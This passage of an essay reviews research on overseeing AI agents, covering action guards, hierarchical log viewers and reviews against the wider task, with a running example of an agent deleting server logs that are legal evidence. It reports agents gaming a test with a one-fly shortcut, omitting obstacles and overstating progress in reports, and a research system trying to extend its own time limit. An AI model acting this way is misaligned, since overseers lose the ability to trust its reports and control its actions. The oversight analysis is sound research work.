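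Planted instructions were the easiest kind of misalignment to detect, and they make up more than half of the misaligned steps in the benchmark. Misalignment that arises without an attacker was harder to detect, and a detached operation would be harder still. The September deletion is misaligned under the second condition, because nobody at the company wanted to destroy the evidence. But DeAction evaluates an action using only the instruction, the run so far and the current screen. None of these includes the customer's claim, so DeAction would probably allow the deletion.

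A guard of this type might still save the archive on server fifteen if someone gave it the engineer's reason for keeping the May logs. It could then flag that an archive from early June may well contain them. Ning and colleagues did not test DeAction with that kind of background information.

### Reviewing a part against the whole

Some mistakes become visible only when the finished part is returned to the larger task. For example, a manager who checks only the sums in a table of calendar quarters will find nothing wrong, but will see the problem when comparing it with last year's report, which uses fiscal quarters. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, describes this as a recurring problem with a standard solution. Handing one part of a job to an AI system makes that part more efficient but can make it fit less well with the rest, so the user should review it against the goal of the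 whole task and then work it back in. Weiss offers no data and assumes that the reviewer is an expert in the field.

Passi and Singh watched experts attempt such reviews in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on routine analyses. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory normally computes an average for each fly and then averages those figures across the group. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the output fell within the permitted margin and passed the test.

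The team discovered the shortcut only when it looked at how the agent had reached its answer. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The shortcut was a detached operation only if nothing available to the agent mentioned the laboratory's practice. Either way, a reviewer who compared the final number with the aim of the study would have been satisfied. In science the method is part of what the activity requires, and reviewers can't check it from the results alone.

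Ryo also had a quicker way to see whether an analysis still made sense. In another task, the agent had to decide when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Ryo plotted the left and right front legs as two lines. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls, and if they don't, something has gone wrong. This check takes seconds, but it depends on knowing how flies walk. The plot can also look plausible when every label is attached to the wrong video frame, which can happen when an agent moves data between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one.

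Reading the whole record is seldom practical. Passi and Singh cite a run in which Magentic-One, a team of five agents from Microsoft, worked on a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log came to 7,230 words.

### Logs arranged by level

Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DiLLS*, address exactly this problem, and like the makers of Tempo they explicitly use activity theory. They first interviewed eight developers, who described working through long logs and taking notes to reconstruct what their agents had been trying to do. DiLLS presents the same run in three views:

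| View | What the developer sees |
|---|---|
| Activity | Each plan the agents tried, why they changed it, and which of its actions they completed, failed or never started |
| Action | The operations that made up one action, in order, with a short summary of each result |
| Operation | The original log, including tool calls and web pages |

A developer might notice in the activity view that one action failed, click on it to find the operation that went wrong, and read only that operation's log. DiLLS fills the upper two views by prompting the agents to describe their plans and assess their own progress, and by adding summaries that a language model writes afterwards.

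Twelve developers each diagnosed one run with DiLLS and another with a chronological log, with 20 minutes for each. In all the runs, Magentic-One had answered a question wrongly. The developers found an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log, and rated their confidence at 4.50 out of 5 with DiLLS and 3.42 with the log. Both differences were statistically significant. Three developers examined each run with each tool, and all three found the same failure in 58% of cases with DiLLS and in 20% with the log.

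Sheng and colleagues sorted the failures into four types. The examples below are from the server clean-up, for comparison.

| Failure type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problematic planning | The plan, or a change to it, could not fulfil the request | The plan deletes old logs, but databases are filling the disk |
| Action skipping | The agents do not follow their plan | They skip a planned check for open claims |
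| Incorrect operation assignment | The orchestrator gives an unclear instruction or picks the wrong agent | It asks a web-searching agent to read a local file |
| Operation completion failure | An agent does not complete its operation | The delete command fails for lack of permission |

DiLLS helped most with problematic planning and action skipping, which a developer can hardly see without an overview of the run. This suggests that the hierarchy was useful, but DiLLS also summarized the run, and the chronological log it was compared with did neither, so the study can't separate the two effects. Summaries may help even without a hierarchy. DeAction judged actions better from a flat list of short summaries, one for each earlier step, than from the screenshots. That result is about a language model rather than a person, but it is a good reason to compare DiLLS with a flat list of the same summaries.

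There was also no answer key, so some of the extra failures that developers reported may not have been real. They may have agreed more partly because they all read the same "failed" labels. The agents' assessments of their own progress were sometimes wrong too. One participant saw that the agents had claimed progress when they had only found the same article URL as under the previous plan. She could check this because she could open the underlying log with one click.

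For detached operations, the main limitation of DiLLS is that the top level of its hierarchy, which it calls an activity, is only the completion of the user's query. In Leontiev's terms, that is a goal, so even the highest view describes an action and leaves out the motive. DiLLS would show the September deletion as completed at every level, and none of the four failure types describes it. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model activity theory's communities, rules and contradictions. Adding a line above the query to state what the work was for and who else relied on the files might let a reviewer see the mismatch, but nobody seems to have tried this.

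### Obstacles missing from reports

Anyone who oversees work from a higher level depends on what the agent reports, and agents sometimes leave out obstacles they met. One subagent, for example, did not report that the World Bank's website had blocked it. Asking an agent afterwards to explain what it did is a poor remedy because, as Passi and Singh point out, such explanations are often incomplete, or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

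How much an obstacle matters may be clear only to someone who knows the activity. Suppose the agent on server nine can't find the list of files under legal hold, carries on, and reports "40 gigabytes freed." The report would be true but would leave out the missing list, which may look to the agent like a minor problem with one operation but is the first thing the engineer would want to know about.

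An agent may also remove an obstacle that somebody put there on purpose. Passi and Singh recount how the software company Sakana AI tested a system meant to automate scientific research. When experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A report of the results alone would not reveal this attempt.

A fixed format makes omissions easier to notice. In the Waypoint study, the plans contained 210 criteria for finished work. The agents marked 161 as complete, with evidence, and left open the 49 that needed human judgment. One participant using ordinary plan mode had the agent promise a final comparison with every requirement in the request. The agent never made the comparison, and the researchers discovered this only by searching the session log. An empty box in a fixed format would have been easier to spot.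 Even with a fixed format, the agent supplies the evidence itself, so Felder and colleagues want such records to distinguish the agent's own account from an independent check.

### When nobody knows the whole activity

All these methods work best when the overseer knows the activity better than the agent does. Ryo did, because he knew both the flies and the laboratory's standards. Other overseers know their own work but don't understand the agent. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. Most completed the deliberately simple tasks, but they often misjudged what the agents could do and were overwhelmed by the number of messages the agents sent.

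Sometimes the agent has more information about the activity than the person reviewing its work. An orchestrator may have read about the customer's claim in the company's email, while an engineer who only looks after the servers may never have heard of it. The engineer's approval then adds very little, and the orchestrator would do better to mention the email and ask the company's lawyer.

The necessary knowledge may also be spread across several people. Leontiev traced the separation of goals from motives to the division of labour, and a company divides its knowledge in the same way. The lawyer knows about the claim, the engineer knows about the disks, and the person who wrote the script that packs up old logs may have left years ago. None of them could identify the archive on server fifteen as evidence without the others. Passing the decision to a manager who knows about neither the claim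 nor the script would not help.

Passi and Singh warn that the user in such an arrangement can become a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The description fits the engineer who clicked "approve" on server fifteen fairly well. Passi and Singh want organisations to decide in advance who can stop an agent, give those people enough time and expertise, and add reviews by teams and by the organisation itself. Their evidence is qualitative and comes largely from one laboratory, so it can't show how much these measures would help.

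A more ambitious idea is to let the agents keep track of the whole activity. Passi and Singh discuss an essay by Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha, "From Hierarchy to Intelligence", which imagines AI agents coordinating a company's work and reducing its need for managers. Such a system could connect the lawyer's email with the engineer's archive if both were on record. But with fewer managers, fewer people could notice when it made the wrong connection.

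A company can also prepare for cases that nobody will recognise in time. The lawyer can enter the May outage in a register of legal holds without knowing where the logs are, and the harness can block deletions until the agent has checked the register. Failing that, moving files that nobody can yet identify to cheap storage is safer than deleting them.
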